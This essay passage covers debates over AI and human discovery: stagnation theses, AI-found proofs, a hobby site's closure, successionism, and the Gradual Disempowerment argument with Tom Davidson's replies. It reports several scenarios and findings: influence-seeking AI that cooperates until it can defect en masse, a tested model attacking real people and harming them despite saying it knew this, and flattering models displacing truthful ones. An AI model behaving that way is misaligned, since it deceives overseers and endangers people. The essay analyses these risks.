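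In *My Doubts about The End of Science*, Horgan admits that studying quantum mechanics with the mathematics made him less sure of his thesis. But in *Epstein and The End of "Pure" Science*, Horgan (2026) decides that his book "wasn't gloomy enough" and doubts that AI will bring real breakthroughs. He wrote that in February, before AI proved a long list of famous conjectures. Those proofs count against his doubts about AI but don't refute the book, because they answer questions that mathematicians had already posed. He lists how the universe began, how life began and how matter produces a mind as unsolved mysteries, and a testable answer to any of them would be strong evidence against him.

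The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the inventions of the century after 1870 changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. Running water, for example, ended the work of carrying buckets into the house, and no later invention can end it again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet, and has hardly become faster since. After 1970, he argues, progress was mostly confined to entertainment, communication and computing. In an earlier paper he asked readers to choose between keeping only what had been invented by 2002 and having all the newer gadgets as well but giving up running water and indoor toilets. He also expected an ageing population, weak gains in education, inequality and debt to hold back American incomes regardless of what was invented.

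An essay from the Hudson Institute calls the case for stagnation strong but argues that AI and the COVID pandemic have largely refuted it. That conclusion is premature for Gordon's version, since AI has not yet changed the ordinary home as much as plumbing did. But his argument has a gap, because the fact that each great improvement can happen only once doesn't mean they have all happened. Ending most cancer, which Amodei expects, would belong on Gordon's list, and it hasn't happened yet.

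Horgan and Gordon need to show that the world is running out of important things to find, because a fall in research productivity could also mean that people are running out of ways to find them. AI may help to distinguish between these explanations, because it adds a great deal of research effort of a new kind. If that effort turned up only details, their case would be much stronger.

### Discovery without discoverers

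In a 2026 essay for the magazine Compact, Gregory Conti, who teaches politics at Princeton, foresees "more science but fewer, or no, scientists", and thinks this would be a terrible loss. He argues that societies wanted poets as well as poetry, and statesmen as well as policy, and that until now the long struggle to produce the work has also formed the people who did it. If a machine produces the work, nobody goes through that struggle.

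His other argument is about vocation. He borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's idea of states that are "essentially byproducts", which people can't reach by aiming at them. A surgeon gets a sense of purpose from her work because she believes she is healing the sick. If she operated only to feel purposeful, the feeling wouldn't come. Conti thinks AI will put everyone in that position. Once pressing a key works as well or better, people can't keep believing that their work matters, and only hobbies remain.

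Most people are already replaceable. If one surgeon retires, another will operate, and someone else would eventually have discovered most theorems. The surgeon is still right to think that her work matters, because somebody has to do it and today that is her. If a good enough machine meant that nobody had to, her position would be even worse than Conti suggests, because insisting on operating herself would put her patients at greater risk. A mathematician who insisted on finding her own proof would harm nobody, so mathematics is a good case for asking what is lost when a result is true and useful but no person found it.

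### What mathematicians say they have lost

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-generated results in mathematics and related fields. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is even to approximate the best answer to many practical problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, quotes the messages she sent him that night. She wrote that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". But she also thought there was a lot to learn from the aliens, and that mathematics might become heavenly for people with ideas that AI could check and carry out.

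In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis describes how closely the distribution of prime numbers follows an expected pattern. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, compares the news to waking up to find the mountain outside the bedroom window gone. But the hypothesis keeps most of its usefulness, because mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that hold if it is true, and all of them now hold, whoever or whatever found the proof.

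People do not yet have an explanation for the theorem. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code that software has checked and nobody has read through. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a real proof must give people insight they can share. The theorem is just as certain without that insight, however "proof" is defined, but they are right that mathematicians wanted more than certainty. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

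People may still come to understand a result after it is proved. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, wants the profession to give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting it, until each theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Bessis had already left academia when he announced a theorem at the bottom of his last slide at a conference, and he never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but came to think that by claiming credit for the result he had removed anyone's reason to. AI could remove that reason across a whole field by proving everything first.

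AI may also become better than people at explaining proofs. Nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf, so understanding would still be valuable to the person who has it, but it might no longer be useful to anyone else. Mathematicians would then keep much of what they love about their subject, though Conti would be right about vocation.

Tao also replies, according to The Decoder, that mathematicians would still have to decide which results matter and what research should aim at. This is a stronger role, because what is worth knowing depends partly on what people care about. But choosing good problems takes expertise, and people have mostly acquired it by solving problems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), thinks there is a chance that human expertise in mathematics will be "totally lost". The mathematician Collas (2026) asks whether institutions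 will keep funding the work of reaching shared understanding, which they never knew how to value. Crawford's board of directors would face the same loss of expertise.

Mathematicians have coped with machines before by moving on to harder work. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that in 2014 Jordan Ellenberg expected mathematicians to reclassify whatever machines could do as "computation". He compared them to action heroes outrunning a fireball. This strategy works only as long as there is harder work that machines can't do.

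Others think taking part is enough. In *A Second-Rate Mind's Apology*, shoubidouwah (2026), an amateur, describes opening a topology textbook with pleasure on the day of the Riemann proof, and writes that people will go on discovering things all the time but "will just never be the first". Nearly everyone who enjoys mathematics was already in that position, so this loss falls mainly on a few people at the frontier, though for them it is real. *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026), written by a researcher, expresses doubt that anyone would stay in the profession without finding the process satisfying, and both excitement and grief at how it is changing.

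None of this shows that AI companies should leave mathematics alone. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, protesting that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson calls that position untenable. He argues that anyone may try to solve an open problem, and that mathematicians' career interests alone don't show that holding back would serve the public. Restraint would also be impossible to enforce once anyone with a subscription could do the same work. Conti wants a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, but a patient waiting for a cure would hardly agree to wait longer so that a human could find it.

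### The closing of decomp.dev

If taking part is enough to make an activity worthwhile, hobbies should be safe from machines. The website decomp.dev tracked the progress of projects by people who rebuild the source code of video games for fun. Willison describes the strictest form of the hobby, in which people study a game's machine code and write new code until it compiles into exactly the same instructions. A moderately sized game took a team several years.

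Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that the administrator of decomp.dev, who goes by Encounter, announced on 15 October 2026 that the site was shutting down. Kicevski (2026) explains in *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* that the site disabled its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but kept tracking existing ones on their individual pages.

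Encounter agreed that AI could speed up the work a great deal with human guidance and review, and did not blame AI itself. One hobbyist's slow progress on the game *Snowboard Kids 2* had already accelerated sharply when he changed how he used a coding agent. The trouble came from people who copied unfinished projects, had AI "finish" them and gave little back. Others rushed out barely working PC versions of games while the volunteers were still rebuilding the code. The volunteers had mainly wanted to understand how the games worked, according to Encounter's statement in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026).

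The progress figures had motivated people well because every fraction of a percent took human effort, which taught them something about the game. AI could raise the figure without anyone learning anything. Encounter called the result "a hollow numbers game". Chess players avoid this by keeping computers out of their tournaments, but the decompilers published their code for anyone to use and had no similar way to keep people out. They can still rebuild games by hand, but they have lost much of the community that made it worth doing, which suggests that even hobbies may need some protection.

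### Life in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if machines could do everything better. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology is close to its limits and people have dealt with the problems of AI safety and government. He assumes this good outcome so that he can look at purpose separately.

He distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy. In the shallow kind, nobody needs to work for a living, but people still have reasons to exercise, study or look after their homes. Deep redundancy removes those reasons too. There is less point in going to the gym if a drug makes you just as fit, or in studying for years if a machine can put the knowledge straight into your brain.

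Bostrom thinks life could still be very good. People could have more pleasure and richer experiences, and do things that are worth doing in themselves. They could also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A machine could put the ball in the hole more easily, but that wouldn't achieve the golfer's goal, which is to do it herself with a club. Other people and tradition would also give them some purposes. For example, if a friend wants you in particular at her wedding, a robot can't go instead.

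This answers part of Conti's argument. A golfer cares about her score while playing, not about feeling purposeful, so a sense of purpose can arise as a byproduct. But nobody needs a golfer's skill the way patients need a surgeon's. Bostrom can replace purpose more easily than he can replace usefulness to strangers. Happily retired people may not consider that a great loss, but most of them were useful to others before they retired.

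Conti is right only if people become unnecessary to discovery and the value of human achievement depends on its being necessary. The evidence for the first condition is strongest in mathematics, but even there Alpöge wrote only that Claude had far outpaced him "near the finish line", which implies that he was some use earlier. The Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review reports that AI companies present their systems as making discoveries on their own, while critics argue that new knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing stock of tools. No experiment could settle whether achievement has to be necessary to be valuable. Someone who loves mathematics for the understanding it gives has lost less than someone who wanted to add to it.

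### Successionism

Successionists accept that machines will become the source of progress, and see this change as an inheritance. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave that name to intelligent machines. He argued that people pass on culture as well as genes, and that culture has come to matter more, so machines that carried on human knowledge would be our descendants even without our biology. In *Robot* (1999) he wrote that we should give these descendants every advantage, and step aside when we have nothing more to contribute. He didn't think everyone would have to be left behind, because he believed that a person is a pattern that a machine could copy, rather than a particular body.

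The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through trial, error and reward), argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to AI-enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no single authority can speak for humanity and decide what should happen, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He also thinks people can choose to see AI as their offspring and be proud of it, as part of a larger change in the universe from things that copy themselves to things that intelligent beings design.

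Each step can be disputed. Governments have sometimes acted together without a world authority, as they did to protect the ozone layer, and Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence must turn into power. But even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen, and someone who accepts them could still think it a catastrophe.

Yacobi (2019), in *The Fading of Human Civilization*, gives a reason to welcome a peak in the human part of progress. He asks whether human survival matters more than the survival of intelligence, and suggests that people may be too irrational and self-destructive to be its best carriers. If saving intelligence means a complete transformation into rational and unbiased beings, he writes, "then so be it". Yet he wants these beings to keep compassion, curiosity and other human values, and he doesn't know whether an artificial intelligence could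 be self-aware.

That uncertainty leads to the main objection, that progress has to make things better for someone. Knowledge and technical ability might keep growing in a world of machines, but if the machines felt nothing, the growth would benefit nobody. Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares such a society to a Disneyland without children. Intelligence is valuable largely because of what it does for beings who can enjoy or suffer, so it would be odd to give up humanity just so that intelligence survives.

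If machines do have experiences, their lives might go very well, and a successionist can fairly say that it is prejudice to ignore this because they are not human. But their gains would not make up for what people lost, unless one thinks that only the total matters, not who receives it. The comparison with children is weaker than it sounds, because parents grow old whether or not they have children, while humanity doesn't have to die out to make room for machines. Raising a child also doesn't usually require parents to give up their home.

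Successionists would therefore have to show that machines can have good lives of their own and would care about things worth caring about. They would also have to justify the loss to people who did not want to be succeeded. Moravec's copies would help with that only if each copy really was the same person as the original and people were free to refuse.

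## The case that people are gradually losing control

Successionists want people to hand control to machines deliberately, but people might also do it without meaning to, as when a manager lets software choose suppliers or a minister lets it draft a law. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that enough of these choices could leave humanity with no real say over its future, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper appeared later that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

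### Going out with a whimper

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) had already described a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Christiano, an alignment researcher, began by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A campaign can find out by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to build the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so he expected it to make people much better at reaching measurable goals while progress on the others lagged.

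The measures would then stop reflecting what people cared about. Police could cut reported crime by hiding their failures and discouraging complaints. Investors could own increasingly profitable companies and try to change the world with the money, while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would have its own measurable goal. Christiano thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, because the appearance of prosperity is also easy to measure.

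He also described a more violent ending. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. During a war or a serious cyberattack, so many of them might stop cooperating at once that people couldn't recover. People might also lose control without any visible disaster, and discover it only when, for example, a general gave an order and nothing happened.

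Christiano expected these failures if developers didn't manage to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers built such AI, and much of the dispute about their paper concerns that claim. They also cite Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

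### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six claims. The first is that the large systems that run society, such as governments and the economy, mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees they will keep doing so. Kulveit and colleagues call such systems fairly well aligned, using the word for institutions as well as for AI.

The second claim is that people keep these systems aligned in two ways. Explicit influence is deliberate action, such as voting, striking, or boycotting a company. Implicit influence exists because institutions can't work without people. In the earlier example of a town's food supply, residents can vote out a council that runs the supply badly. The council also needs drivers, who will stop driving if they can't afford to eat. A clerk who thinks an order is cruel may process it slowly or lose the form. Nobody designed these implicit safeguards; they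 exist because the town employs people.

Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence is the more important kind. They say it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it, which also makes the claim hard to test. The closest examples of such a society are countries that live off oil and need little from their citizens, but even they need people to run the ministries and guard the pipelines.

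The third claim follows from the second. As AI takes over the work, people have less influence as workers and as consumers. A strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers, and a boycott has little effect if the boycotters have little of the money.

The fourth is that institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. A gambling company today can try only so many ways of keeping an addict playing, and some of its employees may refuse to help. An automated company could try millions of ways, and it would have no employees who could refuse.

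### The economy

For now, the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people. Consumer spending is about 70% of US output. The labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for work rather than ownership, has stayed around 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she has money to spend because she does useful work herself. If AI does the work, most of the money will stop going to workers, and businesses will have less reason to produce things for them.

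Kulveit and colleagues, like Amodei, doubt that workers displaced by AI will find other work, as workers displaced by earlier machines did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect displaced workers to move into directing and checking AI, but competition could threaten those jobs too.

Competition can push a firm to hand decisions to AI even if it would rather not. If its rivals let AI set prices and choose investments in seconds, a firm that waits for a committee will lose business. AI workers are also cheap to copy, and employers owe no minimum wage or social security contributions for them. The shift to AI can begin before the technology is ready. Suppose a law firm expects AI to do its junior lawyers' work in five years. It has little reason to train juniors now, so in ten years it will be short of senior lawyers and will need the AI whether or not it is good at the work.

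AI systems would also do more of the spending. They already recommend products, trade shares and manage deliveries. In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that would be booming by the usual statistics while devoting almost all its effort to building computers and running calculations that no person understands or has any use for.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs, songs and stories as things that compete to spread from mind to mind. Some spread because they help people, as a good recipe does, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But the harm has always been limited, because an idea that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. If AI systems can write, pass on and select ideas, an idea can spread without human believers, and even an ideology that called for the end of humanity would no longer die out with its followers.

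A small example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and companies trained later models on this text. People could then get Sydney-like behaviour from another company's model with a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but Sydney spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

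People took decades to become wary of spam, online propaganda and addictive feeds, and they are still not very good at it. AI could produce new and subtler versions of these faster than people learn to recognise the old ones. It can also offer unlimited patience and affection, which most people can't get from their friends, so even those who know the risks may decide it is worth using.

Human culture might still do well even if it loses power. Kulveit and colleagues compare its future to the current position of Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence over the countries around them. The comparison usefully separates the quality of a culture from its power. But it leaves out that settlers took land and power from Indigenous peoples by force, whereas Kulveit and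 colleagues are trying to describe a loss without conquest.

### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this need helped make states more responsive, since a government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to keep his police and army on his side, and officers may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI produced most of the tax revenue and did most of the policing, a government could neglect its citizens with less risk to itself. AI surveillance could also let it stop a protest before anyone gathered.

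David Duvenaud, one of the six authors and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed this in August 2025 with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Wiblin asked why people without jobs would lose political power, since they would have more time than ever to make trouble and AI to help them. Duvenaud replied that this was exactly why governments would restrict them. A state can tolerate people who block roads when most of the population has to be at work, but perhaps not when 30% or 40% of it is free to protest every day. It would also no longer need people to travel and do business freely.

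Duvenaud expects voters to elect politicians who promise to keep humans in charge but then find that they can't slow automation without falling behind other countries. He also expects citizens to turn against one another. People who earn their own living can succeed without hurting anybody else, but if everyone lived on a universal basic income (a regular state payment to each person) and the total were fixed, any extra money for one group would come from another. He concedes that people might instead persuade the government to pay everyone more.

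People could also lose the ability to understand the law, even if no one repealed any of their rights. If AI drafted most legislation and helped to interpret it, statutes could grow far longer and more complex, because length would no longer be a burden to the people writing them. Citizens would then need AI to find out what their rights were. Crawford counts this help as a gain, and it could be one, but a person can get better legal advice than ever before and still be less able to tell whether the law is fair.

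### Why one loss speeds up the others

The fifth claim is that these systems affect one another, so people can't count on one that works well to fix one that doesn't. Harmful influence passes between them as easily as good influence. A government can restrain a company, but a company can also use its money to get laws that protect its profits. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its profits to influence both governments and public opinion.

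Attempts to preserve people's control over one part of society can weaken their control over another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state taxes the AI companies to support everyone. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens lose the leverage they had when the state depended on their taxes, and the state gains leverage over them because they now depend on its payments. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help limit that, but would also make the state more vulnerable to AI-made culture that shapes what voters want.

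In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson asks why the three systems wouldn't keep one another in good order, given that they start that way. The links between the systems don't rule this out. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore depends on something pushing all three in the same direction at once, and they think competition does so. Companies compete for customers, states compete for military and economic strength, and both do better by relying less on people. If the competition were mild, or governments agreed to limit it, much of their fifth claim would fail.

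### Richer, with less say

The sixth claim is that if all these systems drift away from people at the same time, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events. This disempowerment is relative while people stay comfortable and becomes absolute once they struggle to meet basic needs.

People can grow richer and less influential at the same time. Suppose, for illustration, that a human economy and a machine economy each start with an output of 100. The human economy grows by 2% a year and the machine economy by 20%.

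| Years | Human economy | Machine economy | Human share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 122 | 619 | 16% |
| 20 | 149 | 3,834 | 3.7% |
| 30 | 181 | 23,738 | 0.8% |

After 30 years, people are 81% richer but hold under 1% of the total. Someone who looked only at her own income would see it rise steadily throughout.

Her share matters because some things are in fixed supply. Suppose both economies spend the same fraction of their income on land. People would begin with half the land and end with under 1%, about one sixty-sixth of what they started with. They might have wonderful films and medicines and still be unable to afford a field to grow food in. In this way, relative disempowerment can become absolute without any fall in measured income, until food itself becomes too expensive.

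Duvenaud describes the same sequence in his interview with Wiblin. He expects a long, comfortable period first, in which people live in something like luxury apartments and hardly notice the machine economy growing around them. The danger comes after that economy has doubled many times, when land or energy runs short. He suggests that by then a family with an acre of land might seem criminally wasteful, because the same acre and sunlight could run millions of virtual beings whom many consider more deserving.

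The family wouldn't have to bid for its acre if it already owned the land and the law protected its title. The calculation also assumes that people own none of the machine economy, and the result depends mostly on that assumption. If they owned two fifths of it instead, their part would be worth 9,495 after 30 years. With the 181 from the human economy, they would have 9,676 out of 23,919, or about 40%. As the machine economy outgrows the human one, people's share of the total approaches the fraction of the machine economy they own, almost regardless of how fast either economy grows.

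But only the owners have this 40%. As in the first version of the example, people who own no part of the machine economy are 81% richer but together hold less than 1%.

### Who gets the income?

Davidson's main objection is that even if people stop earning wages, they will by default still own the machines and companies. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income they produce goes to their owners. If they earn wages, competition should push those wages down to the cost of running them, because companies can quickly make more chips and more copies. The AIs would then have nothing left to save, and governments could tax any savings they did have. Davidson doesn't see why competition would make anyone give property to an AI, since owners can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and keep the money themselves.

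He therefore expects power concentration, in which a small group of people gains control over everyone else. He agrees that states may stop caring about citizens whose work they don't need, and he thinks it important that this could leave a small elite in charge without their plotting a coup. But he can't see how the elite itself would lose power unless its AI were misaligned. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved and everyone still loses control is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

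In the discussion of Davidson's notes, Kulveit pointed out that property rights exist only because states enforce them, so an economy in which people live on their investments depends more heavily on the state. Davidson asked why it would depend more heavily, since property already depends completely on the state. Another participant defended Kulveit's point, answering that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This is a good answer, but it shows only that people would be in more danger if a government seized their property, not that a government would seize it.

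A critic also challenged Davidson's claim that AIs would be too poor to matter. By the same reasoning, the critic said, monkeys had nothing to fear from humans, because humans would breed until they could only just feed themselves. Davidson answered that nobody in the human economy works for monkeys, whereas an AI economy would still produce goods for its human owners. His answer holds only while the owners' wishes actually direct the economy. AI-run companies might also describe their spending on themselves as a business cost, which would make it hard to tax and for owners to notice.

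Duvenaud told Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep collecting a small income forever, and he thinks it plausible that they would. But they would own a vast economy they didn't run or understand, and he doubts that those who did run it would respect their claims indefinitely. He notes that English landowners had every advantage before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the wealth it created.

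### Do owners and rulers stay in charge?

Davidson expects people who keep their money to keep their culture too. AI may produce most of what they read and watch, but they will choose what to pay for. People who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who do well.

Kulveit thinks this takes too economic a view of culture. Economists usually start with what consumers want and ask how the market supplies it, but culture largely determines what consumers want. Whoever produces most of the culture therefore shapes the demand for it. He observes that anonymous social media accounts, whose owners have almost no money, can influence the opinions of some of the richest people in the world. Davidson replies that people will own the AIs that produce culture, so people will still shape one another's wishes. That would be reassuring if the owners chose the content for its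 effect on readers, but another participant expects them to publish whatever earns the most, as owners of clickbait sites do now.

They disagree more sharply about rulers. Davidson can't see how a president or the head of an AI company would lose power while advised by honest, superhuman AI. Only a few countries and companies lead the field, so few people would need to coordinate. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and their AIs could warn them of what was coming and help them reach an agreement.

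Kulveit answers that the people who formally hold power often don't hold it in practice. For example, the British government still collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how it spends them. He also rejects the idea that a few dozen people control a state like a machine. He thinks a person nominally in charge of a large institution often serves it more than they control it.

Davidson then asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. Suppose a finance ministry relies on one. If it serves the minister personally, she gains enormous power. A whole government of such systems under a president would amount to a dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist. If it serves the ministry, it will follow the ministry's interests and procedures, and the minister may end up signing whatever it puts in front of her. Davidson asks why she wouldn't foresee this and change the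 AI's goals. He also asks why an AI faithful to the state wouldn't protect citizens, since that is the state's official purpose.

The answer depends on whether the AI learns the ministry's stated purpose or its actual behaviour. If people train a system by rewarding it for getting budgets approved on time, it will learn to do that, whatever is written in the constitution. The minister could correct it, but she would have to notice the difference, understand it well enough to describe what she wanted instead, and accept some late budgets. One minister could do this, but it is less likely that every minister in every country would, especially if late budgets made their parties lose elections.

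Other replies to Davidson make this point about trade-offs directly. One of the co-authors thinks that even well-advised leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for their AI taking over afterwards. If some leaders accept, the rest come under pressure to do the same, because they need power now to have any later. There may also be no way to divide the gains from cooperation that all the parties think is fair. Leaders today can get good advice but often appoint bad advisers, so honest AI wouldn't help those who preferred not to listen.

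For most people, losing control to machines may differ less from losing it to a small human elite than the debate suggests. In the second case, a few hundred people keep control and the other eight billion lose it. The distinction still matters for what could happen next, because the members of a human elite have children, neighbours and perhaps a conscience, and they can change their minds.

### How far people can rely on aligned AI

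Davidson's reassurances about advice, investment and coordination all rely on AI that honestly serves its owner. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026), a government body that tests AI models, reported in October that an Anthropic model had tried to attack real people during a security test in July. The people had nothing to do with the test, and the incident caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated reruns the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. One incident in a test is far from humanity losing control, but it is a reason not to assume that developers have already achieved alignment.

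The distinctive part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns AI that is neither treacherous nor perfectly faithful. Davidson doubts that AI could stay like that for long. He argues that companies would have years to work on alignment, using millions of AI researchers that each think more than a hundred times as fast as a person. If those researchers were honest enough to make some progress, their successors would be more honest and make more. If they weren't, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

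The co-author who described the hundred-year bargain disagrees. Developers might know how to build safe AI and still not do so, because a safer system might perform much worse and lose to less careful rivals. Davidson recognises that this could happen. In the same notes he tries to construct the best version of the argument he is criticising. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies develop models and hundreds of smaller firms adapt them. Customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks. Truthful models make their developers look bad, so developers offer fewer of them. People increasingly regard warnings as attacks from the other side. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that gives its owner a tiny benefit and devotes over 99% of its effort to its own purposes.

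He finds this story coherent, and more convincing than he expected, but unlikely. One of his reasons is that cultures often change radically only when an older generation dies, and medicine may by then keep people alive much longer. Someone replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, when they stop working and fall out of touch, and that the paper predicts the same for nearly everyone.

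Davidson also objects to the idea that people lose something whenever they delegate a decision. He argues that humans are often selfish and incompetent, and compares keeping them in charge of everything to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If control means setting goals and reliably reaching them, a better decision-maker can give people more of it. But parents expect to hand decisions over to a child as she grows up, while the arrangement he describes would have no point at which AI handed them back to people. People would still need to be able to change the goals and tell whether the AI was pursuing them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to gradually lose that ability.

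### Were institutions ever aligned with people?

Some critics reject the argument's first claim. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the real danger may be capitalism, the economic system in which companies are developing AI, rather than AI itself. On this view, Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing an alignment that many people never had. For example, a worker in a poor country who labels data for an AI company already has little influence over the global economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead faults such scenarios for leaving out how technology becomes part of a society.

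Kulveit and colleagues accept much of the first criticism. In a footnote, they say they don't claim that institutions are just or satisfy everyone, and they note that markets still support human trafficking. Their argument requires only that people's usefulness sets some limit on how badly institutions treat them. In the discussion with Davidson, one participant observes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributes this to the governments' need for their citizens.

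This limit is weak, because governments have killed millions of people whose labour they could have used. Usefulness also isn't the only thing that protects people. Rich countries spend heavily on people who will never work again, partly because pensioners vote and have working children, but also because most people think it would be wrong to abandon them. If that moral commitment is strong enough to last without the economic reasons, Kulveit and colleagues are too pessimistic. They would answer that the commitment is part of culture, which AI would be changing at the same time.

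The two diagnoses also lead to different remedies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes a wealth tax and a universal basic income to limit inequality if AI causes mass unemployment. In the worked example, these policies would spread the owners' 40% across the population. That would make a great difference to most people, but it would also leave them dependent on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

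## Is discovery slowing, and is AI reviving it?

Crawford's fourth age of growth and Kulveit and colleagues' vast machine economy both depend on AI finding new and better ways of doing things. Neither would develop far if discovery were running out. Stent, Horgan and Gordon argued that it was, based on what they thought was left to find. Economists have studied the same question by measuring how much research it takes to improve a technology by a given amount.

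### More researchers for the same growth

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers equals research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage, so it covers equipment as well as people. Research productivity is growth per effective researcher. If growth holds steady while the effective number of researchers multiplies, research productivity falls.

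The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept this up for decades, but by the 2010s it needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, according to a passage from the paper quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2020).

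*Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary by the NBER, which first issued the paper, describes a similar pattern in medicine and farming. Average yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, at a fairly steady pace. Meanwhile, research on better seeds grew between threefold and more than twentyfold, depending on the crop and on what counts as seed research.

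The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported the finding that research effort across the economy has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant. Suppose 100 researchers produce growth of 2% a year. If research productivity halves in 13 years, the same 100 people will then produce only 1%, and it will take 200 to get back to 2%. It will take 400 after 26 years and 25,600 after 104, and no country can keep that up for long by training more scientists.

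One objection is that any one technology becomes harder to improve while new ones emerge. Candle-makers must have found it hard to improve candles by 1880, but that hardly mattered once there were light bulbs. The figure for the whole economy is a partial answer, because it includes new fields as well as old ones and has also fallen.

A better objection is that the decline depends on measuring growth in percentages. Twenty-one doublings in 42 years multiply the transistors on a chip by about two million. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in the early 1970s. Percentages are still the more useful measure, since people care whether a computer is twice as fast, not how many transistors that took. But the finding is that steady percentage growth takes more and more researchers, which is a weaker claim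 than Horgan's that little is left to discover.

### A disputed measure of disruption

In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) looked for a change in the kind of discoveries people make by scoring 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on how later authors cited them. Later authors should cite a paper without its sources if it makes earlier work obsolete, and cite both if it only extends that work. For each paper, the researchers subtracted the number of later papers that cite both it and its sources from the number that cite it alone, then divided the result by the number that cite either.

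Suppose six later papers cite only a new paper, three cite both it and its sources, and one cites only the sources. The new paper's score is (6 − 3) ÷ 10, or 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. Many people took this as proof that science had lost its boldness.

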